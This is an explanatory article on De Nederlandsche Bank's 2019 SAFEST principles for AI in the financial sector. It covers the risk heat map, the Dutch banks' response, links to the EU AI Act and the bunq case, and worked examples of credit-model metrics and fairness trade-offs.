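# The SAFEST principles for AI in finance: De Nederlandsche Bank's 2019 discussion paper

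## What the paper is and how its demands grow with risk

De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB) is the Dutch central bank and prudential supervisor, which means it checks whether banks, insurers and pension funds are solvent, stable and well run. On 25 July 2019 DNB published *General principles for the use of Artificial Intelligence in the financial sector*, a discussion paper by Joost van der Burgt on how such institutions should use artificial intelligence (AI). It contains 17 principles under six headings: soundness, accountability, fairness, ethics, skills and transparency. The initials spell SAFEST, which became the framework's name.

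Van der Burgt is the only named author but writes as "we" throughout, on DNB's behalf, so the principles are the supervisor's view rather than one researcher's. They also cover conduct, meaning how firms treat customers and behave in markets, which Dutch law assigns to a separate supervisor, the Dutch Authority for the Financial Markets (AFM). Van der Burgt acknowledges that fairness is mainly a matter of conduct and calls soundness DNB's primary concern.

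### Status and legal basis

DNB described the paper as its "preliminary view" and took comments until 18 October 2019. It said it would publish the comments and report on the outcome during 2020. The paper is not binding on institutions. Van der Burgt intended the principles to help firms assess their own AI and to help DNB judge whether new regulation is desirable and what direction it should take. Where a stricter rule already covers an activity, that rule takes precedence.

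The Financial Supervision Act is binding, and van der Burgt places the principles in the context of its general duty of "controlled and sound business operations". Section 3:10 requires clearing institutions, credit institutions and insurers to have a policy against conflicts of interest, offences and other conduct that could damage confidence in the firm or the markets. Under section 3:17, the same firms must organise their operations to control their business processes and their financial and other risks. Under section 3:18, a firm that outsources work to a third party must ensure that the third party follows the rules that apply to the firm itself.

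None of these sections mentions AI, but they still apply to it. A bank whose credit model misprices half its loans has lost control of a business process, whatever technique the model uses. Ignoring one of the 17 principles is not an offence in itself, but the same shortcoming could well breach section 3:17. The sections, as DNB reprints them, do not name pension funds, which van der Burgt elsewhere counts among financial institutions. Van der Burgt accepts that existing rules already cover much of this area, but gives three reasons for writing principles anyway: firms find it hard to get an overview of the problems specific to AI, the rules may have gaps, and society may expect more than the law requires.

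Ethics, privacy and security matter to any firm that uses AI, but Van der Burgt argues that finance needs separate treatment, starting with the issue of trust. Many people see a bank or pension fund as close to a utility, and they regard the data it collects as a by-product of the service that it should not sell. Even a lawful use of data can therefore damage its reputation. Van der Burgt also worries about contagion. The global financial crisis showed how fast problems spread through the system, and once AI handles many transactions, a small fault could have large consequences, especially if many firms run similar systems.

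Data are also scarcer in finance than in other industries. Records on credit, pensions and mortgages often represent only one national market, because laws and habits differ between countries, and the Dutch market is small. Frequent changes in financial regulation also make older records less useful. Van der Burgt concludes that, for DNB, strong operational controls could matter more than capital and liquidity buffers when firms use AI. This is a notable position for a central bank to publish, because those buffers are the traditional tools of prudential supervision.

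### Seventeen principles under six heads

The principles are spread unevenly across the six headings. Van der Burgt acknowledges in a footnote that the Monetary Authority of Singapore's 2018 principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency (FEAT) partly inspired the scheme. DNB kept those four and added soundness and skills.

| Head | Number | Principles | Subjects | In FEAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
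| Soundness | 5 | 1–5 | Compliance, financial risk, model risk, data quality, bought-in systems | No |
| Accountability | 3 | 6–8 | The board, risk management, outside stakeholders | Yes |
| Fairness | 2 | 9–10 | Defining fairness, reviewing for bias | Yes |
| Ethics | 2 | 11–12 | An ethical code, agreement with law and values | Yes |
| Skills | 3 | 13–15 | Senior management, risk and compliance staff, everyone else | No |
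| Transparency | 2 | 16–17 | Openness inside the firm, traceable and explainable results | Yes |

Soundness has the most principles, as one would expect from a prudential supervisor. Each principle is a single sentence, followed by a paragraph of suggestions for applying it.

### The heat map

Van der Burgt makes the principles proportionate, so an institution does not have to apply all of them equally to every piece of software. The reasoning has two steps.

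The institution first looks at the scale, complexity and materiality of its AI applications, where materiality means how much an application matters for the continuity of the business or for customers. It then asks what part the application plays in a decision, which van der Burgt calls its purpose. In the usual terms of data analysis, there are five levels. A descriptive system reports what happened, a diagnostic system looks for the reason, and a predictive system estimates what will happen next. A prescriptive system recommends what to do. At the highest level, automation, the system takes the decision itself.

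Van der Burgt then draws a "heat map" with materiality on the horizontal axis, from low to high, and purpose on the vertical axis, from descriptive to automation. The colours range from "limited" application of the principles in the bottom left corner to "integral" application in the top right. The map has no axis for scale or complexity, so an institution has to use its judgement to account for them.

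Three invented examples show how the map works. A tool that summarises notes of telephone calls for a bank's own staff belongs near the bottom left, because it is descriptive and a poor summary wastes a few minutes. If staff later rely on the summaries to settle complaints, the tool moves to the right, even if its code is unchanged. The second example is a model that predicts which mortgage applicants will default, which credit officers consult before they decide. Its predictive purpose puts it halfway up the map, and its materiality puts it far to the right, since mortgages are large for both the bank and the household. A system that refuses consumer loans without human involvement belongs in the top right corner, where the principles apply in full, because it is automated and a wrong refusal can hurt the applicant badly.

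The horizontal axis is also hard to apply to the loan system. If the loans are small, the bank could get every one wrong and survive, so the system is material for customers but immaterial for business continuity. The axis label joins the two with a slash. The sensible reading is that a high value on either is enough, but van der Burgt does not say so explicitly.

The map also has no thresholds or scores. It gives no loan volume or number of customers at which materiality becomes high, and no list of which of the 17 principles an institution may relax in the pale corner. Some of the grading is in the wording of the suggestions. For example, human review is for "material" systems, and a firm's criteria for when a model has failed should become stricter as materiality rises. Many other suggestions apply only "where appropriate" or "where reasonable". Two banks could place the same model differently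 and both be following the paper. This is defensible in a discussion paper but would be awkward in a rule that DNB had to enforce.

### The banks' answer

The Dutch Banking Association (NVB) replied on the last day of the comment period. Its *Response to the DNB discussion paper* (2019) supported the heat map as a valuable starting point for sorting AI models and deciding how closely to validate and monitor them. It proposed one refinement because a system that calculates capital requirements or manages liquidity can endanger a bank without interacting with customers, and fairness and ethics matter less for such a system, or sometimes not at all. A single colour indicates how much of the framework to apply, but not which parts.

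The banks objected more firmly to the definition of AI. Van der Burgt defines it as computer systems "able to perform tasks that traditionally have required human intelligence", wording borrowed from the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The NVB answered that this would make anything done with a machine AI, and urged DNB to narrow the term. The objection to the wording seems right, since adding up a ledger once required human intelligence too. The breadth of the definition may also explain why van der Burgt writes that AI is already widespread in finance, while the banks called its use relatively sparse. The two sides were probably counting different things.

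It is less clear how much harm the broad definition does. The heat map limits the harm somewhat, because a trivial program falls in the corner where few demands apply. The banks argued that supervisors should look at the activity and its context more than at the technology, and on that view the exact definition of "AI" matters less. Institutions still need the definition to decide what they must put on the map.

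In their last general point, the banks asked that SAFEST remain a basis for discussion and not become an operational framework, which would bind only Dutch institutions and cover only prudential supervision. They argued that most of its content was already in law and policy, and feared that technology companies offering similar services would not be subject to it. They asked DNB to align its approach with the AFM and the Dutch privacy and competition authorities, and preferred common rules, at least across Europe.

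### From the heat map to the EU's AI Act

The banks largely got what they wanted, but the two Dutch supervisors, DNB and AFM, kept the rule behind the map. In their 2024 joint report, *The impact of AI on the financial sector and supervision*, they write that the standard for responsible and explainable use rises with the importance of AI in an institution's decisions and with the possible consequences for the institution and its customers. These are the two axes of the 2019 map. A footnote to that passage cites the 2019 paper after a joint report on AI in insurance, also from 2019.

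In their 2024 report, DNB and AFM survey the uses and risks of AI and the rules that apply to it, and say they have no ready-made answers. Their central position is that supervisory standards do not depend on technology, so the duty of sound operations applies to AI systems as it does to anything else. They planned to step up supervision as AI grows in importance, and DNB was examining insurers' use of AI that year. They also found that some existing rules fit AI badly. Banks may use internal models to calculate the capital they must hold, but EU law requires the projections from such models to be plausible and intuitive. Machine learning can produce estimates that are more accurate but counter-intuitive, so DNB and AFM think the framework will need clarification or possibly amendment.

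The report also includes evidence on trust from a March 2023 DNB survey of Dutch households, which received 2,256 complete responses. Of the respondents, 15% were negative about AI in general and 22% about its use by financial institutions. About 62% felt better about that use if somebody supervised it. These results fit van der Burgt's claim that people hold finance to a higher standard, although half of the respondents had no real opinion on AI yet.

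The supervisors later replaced the paper's definition of AI with the one in the EU's AI Act, which covers machine-based systems that operate with some autonomy and infer from their input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. This definition is still broad, but a program that only does fixed arithmetic would probably not meet it.

The AI Act also classifies a system as high-risk or not according to a list of uses, whereas DNB's demands rise gradually with risk. Two of the listed uses concern finance: assessing individuals' creditworthiness, and assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance. High-risk systems must meet requirements on risk management, data quality, documentation, human oversight, robustness and transparency, and institutions that use them must assess the effect on fundamental rights.

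The Act's high-risk list and DNB's map do not always match. The list includes both the invented mortgage model and the automatic loan refuser, even though the first involves a credit officer. It leaves out the call-note tool and a model that manages a bank's liquidity. The liquidity model would sit far to the right on DNB's map, but the Act's purpose is to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, not the solvency of banks. For systems off the list, DNB and the AFM support voluntary compliance with the high-risk requirements, but the binding rule is still the general duty in the Financial Supervision Act, which was van der Burgt's starting point. The loan refuser is also covered by the EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which gives applicants a right to human intervention when a lender assesses them by automated processing of personal data. The directive set 20 November 2026 as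 its date of application.

The high-risk requirements do not apply yet. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and these requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for both financial uses. The EU's legislators justified the delay by pointing to late technical standards and late preparations in the member states. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, shows that only one of the missing harmonised standards, on quality management, had appeared by then. Other parts of the Act already apply, including the bans on certain practices since February 2025 and the duty to tell people that they are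 dealing with a chatbot since August 2026.

In 2026, the arrangements for enforcing this in the Netherlands were still only proposed. The government explained its proposal on 20 April in a letter to the lower house of parliament, the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken en Klimaat* (2026). Ten authorities would share the work, with DNB and the AFM responsible for financial services. The draft law largely assigns enforcement to the authority that licenses the firm, so DNB would check a bank's credit model and the AFM would check that of a lender with an AFM licence. The AFM alone would enforce the transparency rules and certain bans across the whole sector, covering about 6,600 firms of its own and some 340 that DNB licenses.

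The AFM objects to this division. In its *Uitvoeringstoets inzake Uitvoeringswet AI-verordening* (2026), an assessment of whether it could carry out the law, it argues that the Act protects individuals and so belongs to conduct supervision. It wants both supervisors to enforce the high-risk rules and the bans, each from its own role. The point has force, because under the draft a bank's customers would depend on the prudential supervisor to find unfairness in a credit model. The AFM adds that the Act's norms are more detailed than general duties such as controlled operations, and that it will need new expertise to apply them. In *Uitvoeringswet AIV* (2026), the NVB, which represents the banks, asks why DNB and the AFM would not also supervise the AI that financial institutions use in managing staff, which the government wants to give to the privacy authority.

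The AFM cannot supervise compliance with the Act until the law formally designates it. The government has accepted that the law will probably be late, and points out that the Act's obligations apply directly in the meantime. Funding is also unsettled. In *Gewijzigde motie van het lid El Boujdaini c.s*, a parliamentary motion of 17 November, El Boujdaini and Kathmann (2026) observed that the state had reserved no funds for this supervision from 2028 and asked the government to work out, before the spring budget of 2027, what the authorities need.

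## Soundness and accountability: reliable models, good data and a responsible board

As a prudential supervisor, DNB puts soundness first. Van der Burgt considers an AI application sound if it is reliable and accurate, behaves predictably and follows the rules, including those from outside finance, such as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. An institution should be able to show that it has taken every measure it needs to stay in business.

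Soundness matters more when many firms use similar systems. A bank whose credit model underestimates the risk of lending to restaurants will lose money, while competitors with other models will not. If ten banks have bought that model, all ten will lend too much to restaurants and discover it at about the same time. Each may have tested the model with reasonable care, but a bank cannot learn from its own tests how many others use it. In 2024, DNB and AFM raised the same concern about flaws in widely used large language models, the systems that generate text. The five soundness principles nevertheless address individual institutions, and none requires a bank to find out what its competitors use.

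The NVB found soundness loosely defined and took it to mean that a model is fit for its purpose and of known quality. This reading is workable for a single bank, but it leaves out a model's effect on the rest of the financial system.

### Compliance by design and fall-back plans

The first principle is general compliance with the law. Where possible, developers should build the rules into the system, which van der Burgt calls "compliance-by-design". For example, a lender that must prevent excessive borrowing could program an income-based limit that no model score can override. The institution also needs a fall-back plan for core business processes, so that it can keep operating and complying when the AI fails.

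The NVB supported fall-back plans where feasible but saw nothing in them specific to AI, since banks need continuity plans for all their IT. This is mostly right, except that the fall-back for a broken credit model may be a credit officer rather than another IT system. DNB and AFM warned in 2024 that an institution that replaces specialists with AI may no longer have their expertise when the model performs badly or has to be withdrawn. A plan that depends on experienced staff therefore works only if the bank keeps some of them practising their skills.

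### Experts, limits and the choice of metric

The second principle concerns financial and other prudential risks. Van der Burgt wants domain experts to take an active part in building the system. For a model that predicts loan defaults, these would be specialists in credit risk and in managing troubled loans. Where appropriate, the institution also sets minimum and maximum values for the model's output. If a model estimates a new company's chance of default at 0.01%, the bank might raise the estimate to a minimum of 0.1% or pass the case to a credit officer.

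The institution must also justify and document how it measures a model's performance. Van der Burgt names accuracy, precision, recall and specificity as possible metrics. An invented example shows how these metrics differ. Of 1,000 loan applicants, 100 would default. The model flags 150 applicants as likely defaulters, 70 of whom would default.

| | Would default | Would repay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
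| Flagged | 70 | 80 | 150 |
| Not flagged | 30 | 820 | 850 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The 80 good applicants the model flags are false positives, and the 30 defaulters it misses are false negatives. The next table compares this model with one that flags nobody.

| Metric | Meaning | The model | Flagging nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Correct predictions as a share of all applicants | (70 + 820) / 1,000 = 89% | 900 / 1,000 = 90% |
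| Precision | Actual defaulters as a share of those flagged | 70 / 150 = 46.7% | Undefined |
| Recall | Flagged defaulters as a share of all defaulters | 70 / 100 = 70% | 0 / 100 = 0% |
| Specificity | Unflagged good applicants as a share of all good applicants | 820 / 900 = 91.1% | 900 / 900 = 100% |

A bank that looked only at accuracy would prefer the useless model, because 90% of applicants repay. It should instead compare what each kind of error costs. The model prevents 70 defaults and turns away 80 good customers, so it is worth using if the average loss on a default is more than 80/70, or about 1.14, times the average profit on a good loan. If a default costs €5,000 and a good loan earns €500, the model saves €350,000 and gives up €40,000. The bank may well then want to flag more people and accept a lower precision. The applicants it wrongly refuses would disagree, and the NVB rightly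 observed that the choice of targets and metrics affects fairness and ethics as well as soundness.

The example also assumes that the bank knows how all 1,000 applicants would have behaved. In practice, the bank refuses the 150 flagged applicants and never learns which 80 of them would have repaid. It sees only the outcomes of the 850 loans it granted, of which 30 (3.5%) are not repaid, and it cannot calculate any of the four metrics from those alone. To estimate the metrics, it can test the model on older loans, or grant a small random share of the flagged applications and accept the losses.

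Models become outdated, so Van der Burgt wants institutions to retrain, recalibrate and reassess them periodically where appropriate, especially after a significant change in the input data, the economy or the law. For each application, the institution should write down what counts as a significant change and when the model has failed. Staff should also have a procedure for raising problems with the model, its data or its results.

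The choice of metric also matters. If a recession doubles the number of defaulters to 200 in the next 1,000 applicants, while recall and specificity stay the same, the model catches 140 and misses 60. It also flags about 71 of the 800 good applicants. Precision rises from 46.7% to about 66%, even though the share of granted loans that are bad more than doubles, from 3.5% to 7.6%. A bank that used precision as its fail criterion would think the model had improved.

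Periodic assessment is less suited to systems that learn continuously. The NVB pointed out that many AI systems can already adjust themselves slightly with every new data point, which saves maintenance. But it conceded that this could create substantial systemic risk if banks do not understand and monitor it properly. A bank using such a system would have to test its fail criteria continuously.

Article 15 of the AI Act will make part of this binding for high-risk systems, such as the credit model in the example. These systems must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and the provider must state the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. The article does not prescribe a metric for credit models, so the bank still needs to justify its choice.

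### Simpler models and human review

Model risk, the subject of the third principle, is the risk of loss or harm because a model is wrong or because people use it wrongly. When institutions choose a model for a material application, van der Burgt wants them to weigh its explainability, simplicity and reliability as well as its scores. A bank could therefore reasonably prefer a simple model with a recall of 70% to an opaque one with 72%. Models for similar analyses should also be reasonably consistent. If a bank's loss model predicts that 5% of borrowers will default and its pricing model predicts 2%, the bank is charging too little for its loans, judging by its loss model.

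Institutions should periodically assess how wrong results would affect them, and regularly compare the output of material AI applications with that of conventional models. The comparison is useful, but a disagreement does not by itself show which model is right. When a neural network flags an applicant whom a traditional regression model would accept, the network may have found a real pattern or a coincidence in its training data. Institutions also use such models because they can find patterns that traditional techniques miss. The NVB made this argument for machine learning in risk management, and asked supervisors to invest in technical skills and to accept less transparency than regression offers.

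By 2024 the institutions had become cautious. They told DNB and AFM that they kept their models as simple as possible, and that the riskier the activity, the more likely they were to choose a simple model even where an advanced one performed better. Some rarely or never used certain complex models because they did not know how supervisors would judge those models. DNB and AFM doubted that institutions would stay this cautious under competition from abroad.

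Material systems also need human review, for which van der Burgt uses two terms without defining them. A human in the loop takes part in each decision, while a human on the loop watches the system and can step in. In the loan example, an officer in the loop might read all 150 flagged applications and rescue some of the 80 good applicants. The officer would not see the 30 missed defaulters unless someone also read the other 850 files, or a sample of them. An officer on the loop would watch the overall figures and might stop the model if it suddenly flagged 25% of applicants instead of 15%. This costs much less than reading each flagged application but will rarely catch individual mistakes.

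Van der Burgt accepts either form or both, and does not say when an institution needs each. In the 2024 interviews, institutions told DNB and AFM that they valued a human in the loop, meaning an employee who assesses the result before the institution uses it and remains responsible for it. This only helps if the employee is willing to disagree with the model, and someone who approves hundreds of scores a day may stop checking them. Article 14 of the AI Act deals with this more directly than the 2019 paper. It requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and override or stop it.

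### Data quality and archiving

Under the fourth principle, the institution sets minimum requirements for data quality and works continuously to keep its data correct, complete and representative. Van der Burgt points to missing or incorrect data and to two kinds of bias. Selection bias arises when the records cover an unrepresentative group, as when a bank has repayment data only for the applicants it accepted. Survival bias arises when failures have dropped out of the records. A data set of companies that exist today omits those that went bankrupt, whose records matter most for a credit model. The institution also protects the data during collection and preparation, and keeps a structured record of any problems.

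The NVB replied that there is no standard definition of high-quality data. Article 10 of the AI Act requires data sets for high-risk systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors in view of the system's purpose. This is close to van der Burgt's wording and is not a precise definition either, so the institution must still decide what is good enough for the purpose.

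Van der Burgt wants institutions to archive the original data sets they used to train and recalibrate their models. Without them, a bank may be unable to reconstruct why an old model refused someone. The NVB fully agreed with the aim but warned of tension with the GDPR, which requires firms to keep no more personal data than they need. It asked DNB and the Dutch Data Protection Authority to agree on an approach, for example by explaining when a data set is properly pseudonymised or anonymised.

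Neither technique removes the tension entirely. Pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names, are still personal data under the GDPR. Anonymised data fall outside the GDPR, but the bank can no longer find the record of a customer who complains. Van der Burgt gives no retention period, so a bank must choose one and be ready to defend it to both authorities.

### Bought-in AI and dependence on suppliers

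The fifth principle extends all this to AI that an institution buys, outsources or develops with a partner. The institution applies the same internal policy to these systems as to its own, and must understand and control their risks. This follows from the outsourcing duty in section 3:18 of the Financial Supervision Act.

The NVB sympathised but doubted that banks had the power to comply. Banks can be accountable for a supplier only if they can set contract terms and carry out audits. They had already found it hard to audit the whole supply chain of dominant cloud companies, and the NVB expected the same problem with AI. It said common European contract clauses were needed. It also wanted the same rules to apply to non-banks, some of which now have the main contact with the customer.

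The objection about audits was strong in 2019, because the principle gives banks a duty but no means of enforcing it against a much larger company. The law has since given banks more support. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires contracts for critical or important functions to include rights of inspection and audit, and puts the most critical suppliers under European oversight. The AI Act places duties directly on the providers of high-risk systems, whereas financial law, as DNB and AFM noted, had applied to such suppliers only indirectly, through their contracts with institutions.

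Audit rights do not help a bank that has no alternative supplier. In 2024 DNB and AFM said that AI technology came from a small group of mainly non-European suppliers and warned that institutions could not simply switch if one of them failed. In a joint press release in October 2025, the AFM (2025) and DNB warned of growing systemic risk from reliance on a few non-European IT providers, where one failure could hit large parts of the sector. According to Central Banking's *Concentrated IT market poses systemic risks, Dutch say*, the two supervisors counted AI models among the critical functions that institutions increasingly outsource. An outage at Amazon Web Services disrupted IT systems worldwide on the day they published the warning.

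*Digital dependence of the financial sector*, a report by the supervisors AFM and DNB, recommends considering European suppliers where they exist. According to the report, European generative AI applications are already available, and choosing them can reduce the risk of new lock-in. The report also suggests that institutions pursue European alternatives together, so that the suppliers have enough customers to survive. This might reduce dependence on other continents, but the concentration would remain if every Dutch bank moved to the same European supplier.

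Gore-Langton (2026) reported in *DNB warns AI, cyberattacks and debt could rock financial system* that DNB's latest warning, in November 2026, listed several converging risks, including AI-driven cyberattacks, a possible AI bubble and the small number of cybersecurity companies that protect financial institutions. Even a bank with excellent contracts can share its supplier with the whole sector, and the five principles leave that systemic problem to the supervisor.

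### Board members and the risk framework

Van der Burgt writes that an institution may never claim to be less responsible because a model is complex or because a supplier built it. Principle 6 therefore makes one or more board members ultimately accountable for AI applications and their outcomes, for both customers and the institution. This explicitly includes systems from outside the institution. Below the board, the institution assigns operational accountability at every relevant level.

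The NVB accepted that complexity does not change accountability, but wanted the requirements to depend on how a model is used, with lighter requirements for marketing than for operational risk management. It also argued that responsibility should not rest with the technology departments alone. Many of the institutions that DNB and AFM interviewed for their 2024 report had a chief technology officer or similar on the board, responsible for innovation and digitisation. They could name that person as the accountable member under principle 6, although a technology chief may be poorly placed to answer for a lending decision. Because the principle allows more than one accountable member, a bank could add the director responsible for lending.

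Principle 7 brings AI into the general risk management framework, with clear roles for using, managing and auditing it. Banks already work with three lines of defence: the business units that take risks, the risk and compliance staff who check them, and the internal auditors who check both. The NVB considered this structure sufficient and objected to a separate AI policy, which it thought would be less effective than covering AI in the policies for each activity.

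In 2024, institutions used their existing frameworks for AI, and some added requirements specific to AI. One insurer used scorecards with questions about each model's purpose, its data and how to prevent discrimination. Adding such requirements to an existing framework seems a sensible compromise, since a general framework sets out who must check a model but not necessarily what to look for in a neural network.

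### Review on request

Principle 8 concerns accountability to people outside the institution. Where appropriate, a domain expert reviews a particular AI decision at the request of a customer or an auditor, confirms or adjusts it, and explains it. The expert must take account of relevant additional information from the customer once it has been verified. If one of the 80 good applicants in the loan example has just signed a permanent employment contract that was missing from the model's data, the expert can check the contract and approve the loan. Van der Burgt also calls for procedures for such "after the fact" reviews under the principles on bias and explainability. The reviews also help the bank, which otherwise learns little about the good customers it refuses.

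The NVB replied that customers already had this right under article 22 of the GDPR, which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. Where an exception allows such a decision, such as explicit consent, the person can generally still ask for human intervention and contest the outcome. The overlap is only partial, because a loan decision that an officer genuinely makes after reading a model's score is not solely automated.

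The revised Consumer Credit Directive fills much of that gap for consumer loans. Its article 18 gives applicants a right to human intervention even if the decision is not fully automated and a person has the final say. They can ask for an explanation, give their views and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. Van der Burgt had suggested such a review "where appropriate", and it is now a legal right for these loans.

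### bunq and the question of who decides

Most of these principles leave the method to the institution, which raises the question of who decides whether the method is good enough. That question went to court in a dispute between DNB and bunq, a Dutch online bank, over the anti-money-laundering law. The law requires banks to establish the purpose and intended nature of each customer relationship. bunq used data analysis and AI to build a "regular user profile", which it assigned to new retail customers instead of questioning each one. The profile covered, for example, people aged 18 to 60 with up to 150 payments a month and a balance of at most €10,000, according to *Bunq decision leaves room for financial institutions to tailor Customer Due Diligence*, an analysis by the law firm Allen & Overy. bunq asked questions only when a customer's behaviour no longer fitted the profile.

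DNB considered this inadequate and ordered bunq to change its practice on 18 July 2019, a week before the SAFEST paper appeared. On 18 October 2022 the Trade and Industry Appeals Tribunal, the highest court for such cases, sided with bunq on this point. According to *New technologies in customer due diligence and transaction monitoring allowed*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, the tribunal reasoned that the law does not prescribe how a bank must investigate its customers. The bank's information only has to be good enough to assess the risks, and a reasoned assumption can be enough. However, DNB's *Response to Tribunal ruling in bunq case* (2022) points out that the tribunal upheld findings of other breaches, including failures to investigate where customers' money came from and to apply the rules on politically exposed persons.

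Under the ruling, a supervisor cannot reject a bank's method merely because it would have chosen another, but it can still judge how well the bank applies that method. On 6 May 2025 DNB fined bunq €2.6 million for not properly following up warning signs in four high-risk customer files between January 2021 and May 2022. DNB's *Fine for bunq B.V. for insufficient customer due diligence* (2025) adds that bunq could not show why it had reported some transactions to the authorities but not others with similar characteristics. DNB's *Beslissing op bezwaar* (2025), the decision on bunq's objection to the fine, records bunq's argument that DNB was again ignoring that the law is principle-based. DNB rejected the objection in October 2025, and bunq appealed to the court on 24 November.

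## Fairness and ethics: how customers must be treated

Fairness falls mainly to the AFM, but van der Burgt includes it because the financial system depends on public trust. That trust suffers when AI systems put certain groups of customers at a disadvantage, even by accident. The concern extends to what institutions do "individually or collectively". A good borrower whom one bank wrongly refuses can try another, but if every bank uses a similar model, all of them will probably refuse the same person.

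Van der Burgt writes that each institution has to set its own definition of fairness for its AI and show how it makes its systems comply. This applies to systems that search transactions for signs of money laundering as well as to those that help decide on loans.

### Fair inputs and fair results

Under principle 9, developers consider process fairness when they design and train a system. They choose inputs carefully, especially personal attributes, and look for possible sources of unintended bias. This is meant to prevent disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a characteristic such as sex or nationality. A lender that raised the risk score of every foreign applicant would be openly treating people differently because of their nationality.

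Outcome fairness aims to prevent disparate impact, where a rule that looks neutral works out worse for one group. Dutch equal treatment law similarly separates direct from indirect distinctions, which DNB and AFM illustrate with a 2023 ruling on a bank account. The bank required applicants to have a home address in the Netherlands. This is an indirect distinction based on nationality, which is lawful only if it is objectively justified, appropriate and proportionate. The requirement could help prevent money laundering, but the bank did not need to reject applicants without one automatically, since they might have been able to show in another way that the risk was small.

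The institution must also decide which kind of fairness to use. Group fairness means comparing results across groups, such as men and women, while individual fairness means that people in similar circumstances get similar decisions. Van der Burgt accepts either or both. The institution then chooses a way to measure fairness as it has defined it, such as the rate of false positives or false negatives.

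### Why deleting an attribute fails

Removing a sensitive attribute from a system's inputs may not make the system fair, because other inputs can act as proxies that carry much the same information. Van der Burgt gives the example of Amazon, which scrapped its AI recruiting software in 2018 because it was biased against women. The bias reflected the dominance of men in the technology industry. Amazon tried several times to exclude gender, but the software kept relying on proxies. If an employer has mostly hired men, any detail that helps distinguish men from women also helps predict whom it hired, even after gender is removed from the data.

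Banks hold many details that a model could use as proxies for personal characteristics. DNB and AFM point out that payments for medical treatment could serve as a proxy for health, and a home address for income. Deleting the characteristic itself from the data can also make bias harder to find, because a bank that does not know which customers belong to a group cannot compare their results with everyone else's. The GDPR prohibits processing sensitive data, such as health and religion, unless an exception applies. The AI Act allows institutions to use such data to check for discrimination, but only in exceptional cases and under strict conditions.

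### The loan model, group by group

The loan model in the earlier example flagged 150 of 1,000 applicants, 80 of them wrongly. Suppose the applicants belong to two groups and the model does not use group membership as an input.

| | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Would default | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Defaulters flagged | 28 (70%) | 42 (70%) | 70 |
| Would repay | 560 | 340 | 900 |
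| Good payers flagged | 28 (5%) | 52 (15.3%) | 80 |

The model catches the same share of defaulters in both groups, so a bank that defined fairness as equal recall would consider it fair. But good payers in group B would have reason to object, because the model flags them at three times the rate for good payers in group A.

The bank could respond by raising the risk score at which it flags applicants in group B. Suppose this cuts the number of good payers wrongly flagged in B from 52 to 17, or 5%, the same rate as in group A. The model then also flags fewer of B's defaulters, 30 instead of 42.

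| Measure | Same threshold | Stricter threshold for B |
|---|---|---|
| Good payers flagged, A and B | 5% and 15.3% | 5% and 5% |
| Defaulters flagged, A and B | 70% and 70% | 70% and 50% |
| Overall accuracy | 89% | 91.3% |
| Missed defaults | 30 | 42 |

The fairer model is more accurate but misses 12 more defaults. With the amounts used earlier, a loss of €5,000 on a default and a profit of €500 on a good loan, the extra defaults cost €60,000 and the 35 extra good loans earn €17,500, leaving the bank €42,500 worse off. The bank would gain from the change if a default cost less than about 2.9 times the profit on a good loan. Whether the fairer model looks worse therefore depends on the metric and on the amounts the bank assigns to each kind of mistake.

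The new threshold also means that two applicants with the same income, debts and risk score can get different decisions because one is in group A and the other in group B. The bank has improved outcome fairness between the groups, but it has reduced process fairness and given up individual fairness. If the groups were Dutch and foreign applicants, the separate thresholds would be a direct distinction by nationality, which the law generally forbids. The bank cannot simply leave the original gap either, because DNB and AFM expect institutions to remove discriminatory effects when a self-learning model makes a prohibited indirect distinction. A safer remedy would be to look for inputs that separate good and bad payers in group B more accurately, and then apply one threshold to everybody.

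Some of these conflicts have no technical solution. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proves this for three plausible fairness conditions. The first is that a score means the same thing in each group, so that 10% of the applicants with a 10% risk score default in either group. The second is that defaulters have the same average score in both groups, and the third is the same requirement for borrowers who repay. All three can hold only if the groups have equal default rates or the model predicts perfectly.

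The loan example shows a similar conflict. Suppose the model catches 70% of defaulters in each group, and half of the people it flags in each group would default. In group A it flags 28 defaulters and 28 good payers, or 5% of all good payers in the group. In group B it flags 42 defaulters and 42 good payers, or 12.4% of all good payers in the group. The gap comes entirely from the different default rates, which are 6.7% in A and 15% in B.

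No single measure of fairness suits every case, which is a good reason to let institutions choose their own definition. But a bank may pick the measure on which its model already looks best. Van der Burgt limits that freedom a little by requiring the institution to justify and document its trade-offs between process fairness, outcome fairness and accuracy, and to keep the records available for review. A supervisor could then at least see which measures the bank rejected.

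### The banks' case against technical requirements

The NVB agreed that AI should be fair but urged DNB to remove the technical specifications from principle 9. It argued that imposing fairness reduces a system's performance, that nobody had studied the size of the effect in relevant cases, and that it was therefore too early for "fairness-by-design". It also asked what it would mean in practice not to disadvantage certain groups inadvertently, since many models exist mainly to differentiate between customers. It suggested equal treatment in equal situations as a more useful standard.

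A credit model must put some people at a disadvantage to be useful, and refusing credit to the 28 flagged defaulters in group A is not unfair in itself. Equal treatment in equal situations is close to individual fairness, but it leaves open which situations are equal. If a postcode stands in for nationality, the model may distinguish between two people with the same finances because their postcodes differ.

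The argument about performance is weaker. In the example, accuracy rises and the bank's profit falls, so whether performance suffers depends on the metric the bank chooses. The lack of studies would be a reason not to impose a maximum gap between groups, but van der Burgt does not impose one and mentions error rates only as an example. The lack of studies is hardly a reason for a bank not to measure the gap in its own model. The NVB itself noted that even the brightest engineers had failed to foresee biases in their systems, which seems to be a reason to measure.

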